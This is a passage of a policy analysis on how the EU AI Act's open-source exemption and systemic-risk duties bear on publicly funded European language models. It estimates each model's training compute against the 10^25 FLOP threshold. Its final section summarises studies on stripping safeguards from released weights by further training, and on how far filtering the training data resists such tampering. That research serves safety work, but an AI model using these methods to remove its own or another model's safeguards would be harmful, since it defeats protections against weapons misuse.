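The exemption saves more work for a project that publishes its weights but not its data. Without it, the project has to document where its data came from and how it was selected, though it can give this information to the authorities in confidence. Either kind of project would also have to keep its documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use. A grant pays for staff for a few years, but the project still needs someone to answer the AI Office after the grant ends.

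These burdens are small compared with those of Article 55. That article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds its duties to those in Articles 53 and 54 and makes no distinction between licences. A consortium could not avoid Article 55's duties by keeping its weights private and selling access online. When a model enters the stricter class, its provider loses the exemption and comes under Article 55 at the same time, so it is easy to blame the lost exemption for burdens that the provider of a closed model would also face.

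The duties are legally the same for open and closed models, but some are much harder to carry out for open models.

### Whether a provider may release a systemic-risk model openly

The Act does not ban the open release of a systemic-risk model, but Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks. It does not specify how much risk may remain. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice covers this in more detail. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes the chapter as a guide to demonstrating compliance, but adds that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

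The Code is voluntary, but Article 55, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers that do not follow it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission expects these providers to explain their measures, for example by comparing them with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Most publicly funded projects would probably find it easier to sign the Code.

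A signatory has to adopt a safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release. The framework describes how the provider will decide whether a risk is acceptable. The provider must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model. It defines measurable capability levels for each risk, including at least one the model has not reached.

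Before release, the provider tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares the results with its own criteria, adding a safety margin. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the release or withholding the model, and then repeat the assessment. By the day of release, it sends the AI Office a report justifying its decision. The AI Office can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one.

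This comes close to an evaluation gate, since release depends on test results. But the provider sets the limit, and the Code does not require the AI Office's approval before release. Two consortia with equally capable models could make opposite release decisions and both comply with the Code if they justified their criteria well.

The provider also needs independent external evaluators, whose access should include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A provider that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can proceed without one, but it must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty. It can also skip external evaluation for a risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model and scores no higher on the relevant benchmarks.

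The reference model must have reached the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment. The provider must also know the model well enough to have assessed it itself, and providers normally know only their own models that well. A first-time European developer has no earlier model at this scale, but it could perhaps use another team's fully open model, because the weights, data and documentation are available. This would work for EUROPA only if EUROPA's capabilities turned out lower than promised.

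The Future of Life Institute text also shows that the drafters expected some providers to publish weights. Under the Code's security commitment, a provider must protect the weights only until it makes them publicly available for download or securely deletes them. The Code also accepts a public download as one way to give outside evaluators access. Its examples of safety measures include staged access, such as a period before the provider offers the weights for download. A consortium could therefore run the model as an online service for vetted users, monitor the results and publish the weights later, unless its grant agreement sets an earlier release date.

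The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model. Thieves would gain little from stealing such a model because they could download a better one for free. Many European models are likely to fall under this exception. A consortium that expects its model to outperform all open-weight models must protect the weights until release, with a register of every stored copy, encryption, strict access limits and background checks on everyone with access. A single company can meet these requirements more easily than a dozen universities that share a public supercomputer with other users.

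### Duties that are hard to meet once copies circulate

Safeguards are the main difficulty. The Code requires them to withstand deliberate attacks, including attempts to remove them by further training, and requires the provider to take its release strategy into account. Filters on questions and answers work when the model runs on the provider's servers, but anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Experiments are needed to determine whether safeguards built into the weights last any longer. Without good evidence that they do, the provider should assess the risk as though every user had the model without safeguards. That may rule out publishing a model with dangerous capabilities.

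Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is more promising for an open model, because it aims to prevent the model from learning the material at all. But the provider has to filter the data before training, when it does not yet know what the model will be able to do.

The provider also has to allow for capabilities that become apparent only later. According to Recital 111 of the Act, as quoted in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. Because the provider cannot fix weights after publishing them, the safety margin has to cover unexpected risks in advance, including those from better tools that others connect to the model.

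Modifications by other people add to the problem. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25. Retraining a copy to answer dangerous questions would take far less, so the person who did it would have no provider duties under the Act. The Commission justifies its limit by arguing that the original provider cannot foresee how larger modifications change the risk. This implies that the original provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones and should include them in its own assessment, although the Commission does not say so directly.

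Monitoring after release is possible but less informative when users can download the model. The provider of an online service can analyse users' requests and the model's answers. For downloaded copies, a provider has to rely on software repositories, public forums, known malware, user feedback and academic research, all of which the Code lists as acceptable methods. These sources will reveal a popular modified version, but not undisclosed misuse on somebody's own machine.

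Incident reporting depends on the same sources. The deadlines for a first report are two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. They run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, so a provider that hears of an incident a year later has not necessarily missed the deadline. But it must look for incidents in police reports, the press, social media and research papers. It should also analyse the root cause, including the inputs and outputs involved. It will rarely have these for a copy on a stranger's computer, but the Code requires such information only to the best of the provider's knowledge.

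The Code's options of withdrawing or recalling a model achieve little once its weights have been published. Asking hosting sites to delete the model may still be worthwhile if it is so large that few people have the hardware to run it.

However, outside testing becomes easier because evaluators don't need a contract to get access, and independent researchers may find faults that the consortium lacked the staff to look for.

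### Models made only for scientific research

Under Article 2(6) of the European Parliament and Council text, the AI Act does not apply to models built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* describes a separate exclusion for research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market. Neither exclusion is likely to help a consortium that releases its model under an open licence for general use.

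The research exemption covers only models built for the sole purpose of science, but a qualifying open-source licence must also allow commercial use, for example by a bank or an advertising agency. A consortium that grants this permission can hardly claim that science was its only purpose, especially if its funder wanted a product that European companies could use. The exclusion for work before market release ends when the consortium uploads the weights.

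A research-only licence disqualifies a model from the open-source exemption, but it supports the claim that the model serves only science. If that claim holds, the model falls under the research exclusion and does not need the exemption. It is uncertain whether the exclusion applies if anyone can download the model by ticking a box that promises research use. The European Commission gives research-only licences as an example of failing the licence test, but does not discuss whether models released under them might be outside the Act altogether. A non-commercial licence is weaker support for the claim that a model serves only science, since it lets a charity or a hobbyist use the model for purposes unrelated to research.

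A university might instead argue that its release is not a "commercial activity", which is part of the Act's definition of making a model available on the market. It could cite a footnote in the guidelines, where the Commission explains that it raised its compute figure for general-purpose models partly because several smaller examples came from academic groups and non-profits that trained them only for research. The Commission considered these unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. But free supply also counts under the Act if it takes place in the course of a commercial activity, and EUROPA, which is led by a company, would struggle to make the argument.

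Keeping a model in-house does not necessarily avoid the rules either. Recital 97 contains an exception for models that a provider builds into its own systems and uses only for internal processes, but the European Commission says the exception does not cover systemic-risk models.

### Enforcement, fines and the Digital Omnibus

The AI Office used the mildest of the powers the Commission gained on 2 August 2026 when it sent its first requests for information. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and have it withdrawn or recalled. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission cannot yet hold older open models to the same standard as new ones.

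Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be fined for breaching the model rules, giving incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, refusing access to the model, or ignoring a measure the Commission has required. Because 3% of turnover exceeds €15 million only when turnover is above €500 million, the maximum for nearly every research consortium is €15 million, or 60% of the largest possible FINETUNE grant.

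A university is unlikely to be fined that much. The Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, and it may reduce a fine for a provider that has kept its commitments under the Code. It also promised "particular consideration" in its guidelines to providers that had not released a systemic-risk model before August 2025. It made that promise mainly for developers that were training or planning a model at the time, so EUROPA, which won its competition in 2026, may not benefit.

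The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to make the AI Act easier to apply, did not change the open-source exemption. The European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks additions and amendments, and there are none in Article 53. The online *Complete legal library* counts 119 articles in the amended Act, six more than in the original, but the chapter on general-purpose models still has six. The classification rules and Article 55 could still have been reworded without changing that number, and Article 101 is in another chapter, so a provider should check these provisions in the consolidated text before relying on the 2024 wording.

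## What publicly funded projects have released, and how close they come to the threshold

None of the main publicly funded language models in Europe appears to have reached the threshold of 10^25 FLOP in training. Switzerland's Apertus comes closest, at a little over 60% of the threshold, while the largest language models from EU programmes are at about 5%. EUROPA could be the first to cross it. Its training could take less than half the threshold or more than four times the threshold, depending on design choices that Domyn has not published.

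### Estimating compute from published figures

Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × active parameters × training tokens, and most projects publish both counts. In a dense model, every parameter is active on every token. To reach 10^25 FLOP, the active parameters multiplied by the tokens must come to about 1.7 × 10^24. A dense model with 9 billion parameters would need about 185 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as any of the funded projects is known to have used.

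This estimate tends to be too low for legal purposes, because the Commission's guidelines also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data that is not public. The difference does not matter for a small model, but a model whose main training run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP would cross the threshold with about 11% more compute.

Training compute can also be estimated from computing time, using a conversion rate from a set of small models. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Release of 38 Monolingual 2.15B LLMs Trained on HPLT v2* (2025), the consortium and the HPLT project trained 38 models of 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. They used the Finnish supercomputer LUMI, with a budget of about 3,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does most AI training). By the formula, each model took 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP. If the budget is per model (the chips are far too slow to train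 all 38 in that time), each GPU did about 1.2 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that speed, 10^25 FLOP takes about 23 million GPU-hours.

Newer machines need fewer GPU-hours. The GPUs in JUPITER, Europe's largest public supercomputer, have a theoretical peak of about 10^15 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. Large training runs often achieve around 40% of peak speed. At that rate, 10^25 FLOP would take about 7 million GPU-hours on JUPITER.

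### What the projects have published

| Model | Public support | What the developers published | Licence | Active parameters × tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B (OpenEuroLLM) | Digital Europe Programme, EuroHPC | Weights, intermediate checkpoints, code, training logs, most of the data | Apache 2.0 | 9 billion × 10 trillion | 5.4 × 10^23 | 5% |
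| EuroLLM-22B | Horizon Europe, European Research Council, EuroHPC | Weights, web and instruction data, code | Apache 2.0 | 22 billion × 4 trillion | 5.3 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss federal institutes of technology and national supercomputing centre | Weights, intermediate checkpoints, code, scripts to rebuild the data | Apache 2.0 | 70 billion × 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% |
| Olmo 3 32B (Ai2) | US National Science Foundation, in part | Weights, intermediate checkpoints, data, code | Apache 2.0 | 32 billion × 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% |

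All four were trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model, so the Act's ordinary rules cover them if their providers place them on the EU market. These models should qualify for the open-source exemption because their licence, Apache 2.0, allows commercial use, modification and redistribution.

EuroLLM is a project by a group of universities and companies led from Lisbon and Edinburgh. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), its technical report, lists the releases: a base model, a version trained to follow instructions, the multilingual web data, the instruction datasets, and the code for training and evaluation. The team credits a Horizon Europe project called UTTER, the European Research Council, and a EuroHPC grant of computing time. Horizon's general terms would probably have let the team keep the weights private. Unless UTTER's own call added a condition,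 the team released much more than those terms require.

The University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty* reports that the team has a grant of 2 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, starting in 2026, to add speech, images and video to its next models. If the team spent the whole grant on one training run, at the assumed speed, the run would use about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. This is five times the compute used for EuroLLM-22B but less than a third of the threshold.

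EuroLLM has also announced a small mixture-of-experts model with 2.6 billion parameters, 600 million of them active. Training it on 4 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP, too little to meet even the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model.

Portugal's Amalia, a state-funded model for European Portuguese, builds on EuroLLM. If its developers began with the 9-billion-parameter version, they inherited about 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP of training. The Commission would normally treat them as the provider of a new model only if they added at least a third of that compute, which would mean training on about 1.3 trillion more tokens. They probably stayed below this because European Portuguese text is scarce. On any plausible estimate of its training compute, Amalia is far below the systemic-risk threshold.

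The technical universities in Lausanne and Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. No EU grant agreement obliges them to publish anything, so they do not face the conflict between the two sets of rules that the developers of an EU-funded model could. But Apertus shows that a publicly funded, fully open model can get within a factor of two of the threshold. A successor with twice the parameters, trained on the same amount of text, would cross it. The Swiss developers would then lose the open-source exemption and need an authorised representative in the EU.

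Another team could push Apertus over the threshold first by training the 70-billion-parameter model for another 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would bring the total to 10^25. That team would count as the new version's provider because it had added more than a third of the original compute. The extra training would take about 9 trillion tokens, or 2.6 million GPU-hours on JUPITER, and EuroLLM's existing grant is only slightly smaller. A funded consortium of universities could therefore come under the strictest rules without planning a 10^25 FLOP training run from scratch.

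In the United States, the National Science Foundation committed $75 million in 2025 to open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and the chipmaker Nvidia committed a similar amount. Ai2 released Olmo 3 a few months later, so it had probably done much of the work before the grant. The model is therefore more an example of the work the foundation is paying Ai2 to continue than a result of its funding.

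Public support in Europe also goes to companies as time on supercomputers. According to ITPro's *OVHcloud launches European-trained open source AI model*, the French cloud company OVHcloud trained its Olala mini 7A1B on JUPITER and two other European supercomputers. It offers the weights, technical specifications and AI Act compliance documents under Apache 2.0. The model has 7 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active, going by the usual naming convention. It would need to be trained on almost 17 trillion tokens to reach even 10^23 FLOP.

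The Commission now develops open models as well as funding and regulating them. Slator, a news service for the translation industry, reported in July 2026 that the Commission's translation department had released an open model for EU topics in all 24 official languages. The department built it on Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral. Whether the Commission is the provider of the new model depends partly on how much training it added.

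### OpenEuroLLM's deadlines and its shortage of compute

*OELLM's Deliverables* lists three OpenEuroLLM releases that were due on 31 July 2026: the first models, the texts used to train them, and a package of evaluation code.

The models came about four months late. *Europe's OpenEuroLLM Releases Prelude 9B, Its First Fully Open AI Model* (Faisal, 2026) dates the announcement to 3 December 2026, and the consortium calls Prelude its first official model. The small models of 2025 were public long before the deadline, but they hardly count as the initial release in the plan, because their developers trained them to compare languages and datasets and used another company's tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The evaluation code came out sooner than Prelude, and OpenEuroLLM was linking to public repositories for it by early October. The consortium may also have given some items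 to the Commission before announcing them.

In December, the OpenEuroLLM consortium had released the data for the main phase of *Prelude 9B*'s training but was still packaging the data for "annealing", the final phase, in which developers usually switch to their best texts. The instruction-following version of the model was also unfinished, though the deliverable did not require one.

The consortium's release is unusually complete. It includes the model at several stages of training, the training configuration and the logs, so outsiders can follow the training run as well as examine the final model. About 80% of the training text is English, mathematics and code, and the other languages share the remaining 20%. The sources include HPLT's cleaned web crawl, whose legal status is unsettled. OpenEuroLLM offers the data under Apache 2.0, like the rest of the release, but that licence cannot grant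 rights held by the texts' authors.

OpenEuroLLM warns that it has not filtered Prelude for safety or trained it to refuse requests, and that nobody should use it as a chatbot without adding safeguards. The results in its announcement cover language, knowledge and reasoning. Prelude is at 5% of the threshold, so the consortium has no duty under Article 55 to test it for systemic risks, although safety testing is requested in the FINETUNE call, which almost certainly funds the project.

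The delay is consistent with a compute shortage that the consortium had already described. In March, OpenEuroLLM's *First year progress and next steps* (2026) quoted the coordinator, Jan Hajič of Charles University in Prague, on "significant challenges, especially in securing more compute for creating the final models". By then, the project had secured a substantial allocation on four EuroHPC supercomputers for the rest of its term, but it still expected to need more. It planned an 8-billion-parameter model by the summer and a larger one afterwards. OpenEuroLLM has not directly blamed the lack of compute for Prelude's delay, and a project with 20 partners could have been delayed for other reasons.

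The consortium trained Prelude on 1,024 GPUs of the Italian supercomputer Leonardo. The run would have taken about seven weeks at the speed calculated for LUMI, whose chips are of a similar age. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take the same GPUs more than two and a half years. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *OpenEuroLLM* puts the project's total budget at €37.4 million, which must also pay for researchers, data and evaluation at 20 institutions.

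OpenEuroLLM's final models are due on 31 January 2028. A dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would match Apertus and remain below the systemic-risk threshold. Crossing the threshold would take several times the computing time used for any EU-funded open model so far. This seems unlikely, although JUPITER could supply the necessary computing in about 12 days if the project had the whole machine to itself.

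The project's timetable would work poorly for a systemic-risk model. Its full training report, with the details needed for "regulatory compliance", is due on the same day as the final models, but notification to the Commission would be due much earlier.

### The terms of the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The first EU competition for large models awarded too little compute to train a model that reaches the threshold. CORDIS reports that the four original winners of the Large AI Grand Challenge shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. An equal share would support a training run of about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, and all four shares combined would reach only about a third of the threshold. A fifth winner, Multiverse Computing, received 800,000 hours on the newer MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, enough for perhaps 10^24 FLOP.

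The Commission and EuroHPC launched the second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, on 13 February 2026 and gave applicants two months to respond. It would have one winner, with a model of at least 400 billion parameters, whereas the first competition had several winners with models of at least 30 billion. According to Cineca, participating companies had to be established in the EU, under EU control, and experienced in developing models of more than 100 billion parameters.

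The binding details were in a Guide for Applicants, and the competition's terms are known only from official summaries. These agree on most points, but their wording on release differs. Under the heading of compliance, Cineca's summary lists both full alignment with the AI Act and open-science principles "including open weights and architecture". The European Commission referred more loosely to open models that would be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, a trade association that is not one of the organisers, says in its *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge* that applicants must commit to open science and "broad community access". Only Cineca's wording rules out providing broad access through an online service without releasing the weights.

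The size requirement is also open to interpretation. Cineca gives a minimum of 400 billion parameters, but the European Commission and the EuroHPC JU ask for "a computational capacity equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters". The organisers may simply have meant that a mixture-of-experts model's inactive parameters count towards the total, or they may have meant to accept a smaller model that performs like a larger one. By the time of the award in June, the Commission was describing the competition as one for models with more than 400 billion parameters, and the winner has promised to exceed that number.

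None of the summaries specifies a licence, a release date or a requirement to publish data and code. Nor do they explain what happens if the two compliance requirements conflict. Suppose EUROPA crosses the threshold and tests show a risk that Domyn cannot reduce to a level it considers acceptable. Under the Code of Practice, Domyn should restrict or withhold the model, but the competition requires open weights. Domyn could argue that withholding the weights is part of the "full alignment" with the AI Act that the competition also requires. The organisers could reply that Domyn should have designed a model it could release. Both arguments are reasonable on the published wording. The guide or the winner's contract may well settle the matter.

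According to Trabucchi in *Frontier AI Grand Challenge*, Domyn has signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI models. If its signature covers the safety chapter, Domyn has a practical advantage because it has already accepted the procedure it would have to use to justify releasing a systemic-risk model.

Domyn also has experience at this scale. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists two earlier models, Domyn-Large with 263 billion parameters and Colosseum-355B. If Colosseum-355B is dense, training it on about 4.7 trillion tokens would have been enough to reach the threshold, so the company may already have had to calculate a model's training compute under the Act. If Domyn trains EUROPA from scratch, as CNA reported it will, the compute used for earlier models will not count towards EUROPA's total.

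### How much compute EUROPA could need

Domyn's own announcements give no exact figure for either number in the compute formula. When it won, Domyn (2026) said only that the model would have more than 400 billion parameters, and a month later Domyn's *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) added no technical details. The figure of about 500 billion parameters comes from 葉's *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (2026), a Taiwanese article compiled from foreign news reports. The article also gives 2027 as the year of release, which agrees with the promise Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, made in June 2026 to release the model within a year. No statement from Domyn or the Commission confirms the parameter figure, so it is best treated as an assumption for calculation.

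If EUROPA were a dense model with 500 billion parameters and Domyn trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the compute would be

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP,

or four and a half times the threshold. If only 50 billion parameters were active, it would be 4.5 × 10^24, less than half of the threshold. At 15 trillion tokens, the model crosses at about 111 billion active parameters. More text lowers that number:

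| Training tokens | Active parameters at which compute reaches 10^25 FLOP | As a share of 500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 167 billion | 33% |
| 13 trillion | 128 billion | 26% |
| 15 trillion | 111 billion | 22% |
| 20 trillion | 83 billion | 17% |
| 30 trillion | 56 billion | 11% |

The table includes a row for 13 trillion tokens because Domyn has used that amount before. 葉 reports that in October 2026 Domyn released Domyn Edge, a 4-billion-parameter model it had trained on Leonardo with 13 trillion tokens. That run took only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, but it suggests that Domyn has at least 13 trillion tokens of text ready. EUROPA has to cover 24 languages well, and larger models generally benefit from more data, so 15 trillion tokens is probably a cautious guess.

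The share of active parameters is harder to guess. EuroLLM's planned mixture-of-experts model uses 23% of its parameters for each token, and OVHcloud's appears to use about 14%. Training a 500-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take slightly more than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the first ratio, and about 6.4 × 10^24 at the second. Very large models have tended to activate an even smaller share. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which activates 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Domyn activates a similarly small share, EUROPA could be larger than most open models and stay well below 10^25.

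The size of the prize supports the same conclusion. The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year, though the summaries do not explain how the organisers measure capacity. JUPITER has about 24,000 GPUs, and 2.5% of them (600) would do about 7.6 × 10^24 operations in a year at the assumed speed. Adding the same share of LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 would bring the total to about 1.1 × 10^25. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two because the speed is an assumption and EuroHPC is adding machines.

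The prize therefore provides about as much compute as the threshold, 10^25 floating-point operations. A dense model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about four times as much, so Domyn could not train it on the prize alone. Even a run of exactly 10^25 would use nearly all of the allocation, leaving little for experiments, failed runs and testing. Most of that other work does not count towards the Act's threshold, but it still uses up the allocation. A team with only the EuroHPC time would sensibly plan to use perhaps half of it for the main run, which would probably keep the model out of the systemic-risk class.

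Domyn may not be limited to the prize. Stanciuc (2026), in *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*, reports that the company raised about $1.1 billion in August, roughly 90% of it as debt. The money is for expanding Colosseum, a supercomputer that Domyn built with Nvidia in southern Italy. Trabucchi reports Domyn's claim that Colosseum will reach more than 115 exaflops, or 1.15 × 10^20 operations per second. Manufacturers usually quote such figures for less precise arithmetic than developers use in most training. Even at a tenth of the advertised speed, the finished machine would do 10^25 operations in about ten days.

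Domyn's statements on EUROPA mention only the EuroHPC allocation, and Sharka told CNA that EuroHPC already gives Europe what it needs to train a frontier model. But the allocation may not be enough for EUROPA. The EU's legislators chose the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP to capture the leading models of around 2024, while the competition asks for a model that outperforms the leaders of 2026. Developers now get more out of each operation than they did then, which narrows the gap. Still, Domyn is under pressure to deliver on that promise, and it could make the model stronger by training it further on its own large, debt-financed supercomputer. That extra training would count towards the threshold no matter who owned the machine.

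Compute used outside the main training run could also determine whether EUROPA reaches 10^25 FLOP. With 50 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation would have to use more compute than the main run to bring it to that threshold. With 100 billion active parameters and the same number of tokens, about 10^24 FLOP more would suffice. Close to the threshold, even an honest estimate may not establish a model's classification in advance, because the Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. A model estimated at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could turn out to have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. Sharka's promise of a fully reproducible model might help keep the total down, since the compute used to generate synthetic data may not count if Domyn makes the data public.

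Outsiders would need the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens, and the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning to work out EUROPA's legal class. Domyn has published none of these figures, and it has not said which licence or machines it will use. It must have decided some of these details already, or be about to, if it wants to release the model by mid-2027. The Commission could therefore receive a notification months before the public learns which class the model is in.

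### Which funded models face both sets of rules

No released model in this group is known to face both an EU requirement to publish its weights and the Act's duties for systemic-risk models. Prelude's contract very likely requires its weights to be public, but the model is at 5% of the threshold, so it has only the light duties of a qualifying open-source model. EuroLLM-22B has the same duties, and its developers published its weights largely by choice. Apertus is closer to the threshold but falls outside the EU's funding rules.

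EUROPA is the only model that could realistically fall under both sets of rules. The competition requires open weights, and the model's possible training compute ranges from well below the threshold to far above it. If Domyn builds a mixture-of-experts model on the EuroHPC allocation alone, the model will more likely than not stay below the threshold. Heavy use of Colosseum, or a design with well over 100 billion active parameters, would probably put it above.

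EUROPA could be designated a systemic-risk model even if it stays below 10^25 FLOP, because the European Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities. The Commission notes that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive. Domyn sells AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence, to banks, governments and heavy industry, so it would be odd for its largest model to lack those abilities. A model as strong as the Commission announced in June would be a natural candidate for designation even at half the compute threshold.

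OpenEuroLLM's final models and the next generation of EuroLLM are less likely to cross the threshold, because neither project appears to have enough computing time. That could change if either team received one large allocation or continued the training of a model like Apertus. The threshold may also change, since experts and governments have pressed the Commission to update it. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer cover even a dense EUROPA, and only designation could bring the model into the stricter class.

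## Experiments on safeguards and dangerous knowledge in released weights

If EUROPA is placed in the stricter class, Article 55 will require Domyn to evaluate it, and the result will have to hold for copies that other people have changed. Anyone who holds a model's weights can undo its refusal training, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the original training. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that users can also weaken a model's safeguards without noticing while adapting it for an ordinary purpose. Testing only the published version therefore reveals little about the worst that somebody could do with the model.

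Some researchers have tried to keep hazardous material out of the training data and then measured how hard it is to put the knowledge back. OpenAI instead attacked its own model before releasing it. Most of this work concerns biology.

### Filtering the training data: "Deep Ignorance"

The most detailed public experiment on text is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. The researchers trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on ordinary text and others on text without material on dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. By the usual formula, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 4% of the compute behind OpenEuroLLM's Prelude.

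The team filtered in two stages. A program searched every document for terms from a list and passed about 92% of the documents. A small language model then classified those that contained two or more of the terms. Filtering used less than 1% of the compute used for training. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and dropped every flagged document, accepting that this would also remove much harmless biology text. This removed 8.4% of the main training text and 9.4% of the text for the final training phase.

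On the standard multiple-choice test of weapons-related biology knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also built a version that never shows the model the choices together, and on that version the filtered models did no better than chance. The team found no net loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense.

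That last result is encouraging but limited. The models were small and could not compete with others of their size, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss. Removing the biology also makes a model less useful to some users, such as hospitals and vaccine laboratories, which may want a European model because it knows about viruses.

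To see how long the effect would last, the team trained the models further on about 24,000 biology documents, a fairly harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, or 305 million tokens. The best safeguards that developers add after training failed after less than a tenth as much. The tests stopped at 10,000 steps, so that may not be the exact breaking point. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat 10,000 steps as roughly the amount that restores the lost performance, and calculate that the computing would cost less than $100.

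O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, since anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They have more hope that the right text will be difficult to obtain. The documents they used and the related test questions had cost their makers over $200,000, and a truly dangerous collection would require experts who are harder to find. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that the $100 estimate leaves this cost out. Filtering thus protects a model mainly against people who cannot assemble the missing text, and it is unknown how good that text would have to be.

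Ordinary further training on Wikipedia articles also did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the subject. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts how an already trained model processes dangerous topics.

Filtering fails, however, when the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. A model connected to a search engine can fetch such text itself. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using these passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find a document can also read it without a model's help. This is fair for a single abstract but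 less reassuring when a capable model can combine dozens of papers and explain them to a beginner.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. The same team found that models another group had trained on text filtered for toxic content were not consistently harder to tamper with. The team speculates that this is because precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness does not depend on any particular knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

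Filtering therefore suits chemical and biological weapons best among the four risks that the Code of Practice requires providers to consider. Manipulation and loss of control depend largely on a model's behaviour rather than its knowledge. Cyberattacks do depend on knowledge, but that knowledge overlaps so much with ordinary programming that a filter strict enough to work would probably ruin the model as a coding assistant.

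### Newer results on scale and on biological models

O'Brien's team tested only one model size. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models ranging from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They removed medical knowledge as a substitute for weapons knowledge, because models that small know too little about weapons for a useful test. They also compared dropping whole documents with hiding only the medical words and phrases in them, which preserves more of the surrounding biology.

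Filtering out whole documents and filtering out individual tokens both became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with document filtering predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute, while the largest model trained with token filtering only matched an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the compute.

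Durability improved less. Restoring the medical knowledge of the 1.8-billion-parameter model took 13 times as many tokens after the strictest token filtering as after unlearning, a method that tries to erase knowledge from a finished model. After document filtering, it took only 1.5 times as many as after unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* reported a much larger advantage for removing whole documents. The two experiments used different filters, comparison safeguards and measures of recovery, so their results don't contradict each other, but a funder should not assume that every filter makes a model ten times harder to tamper with. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less extra training, relative to their original training, to recover the knowledge.

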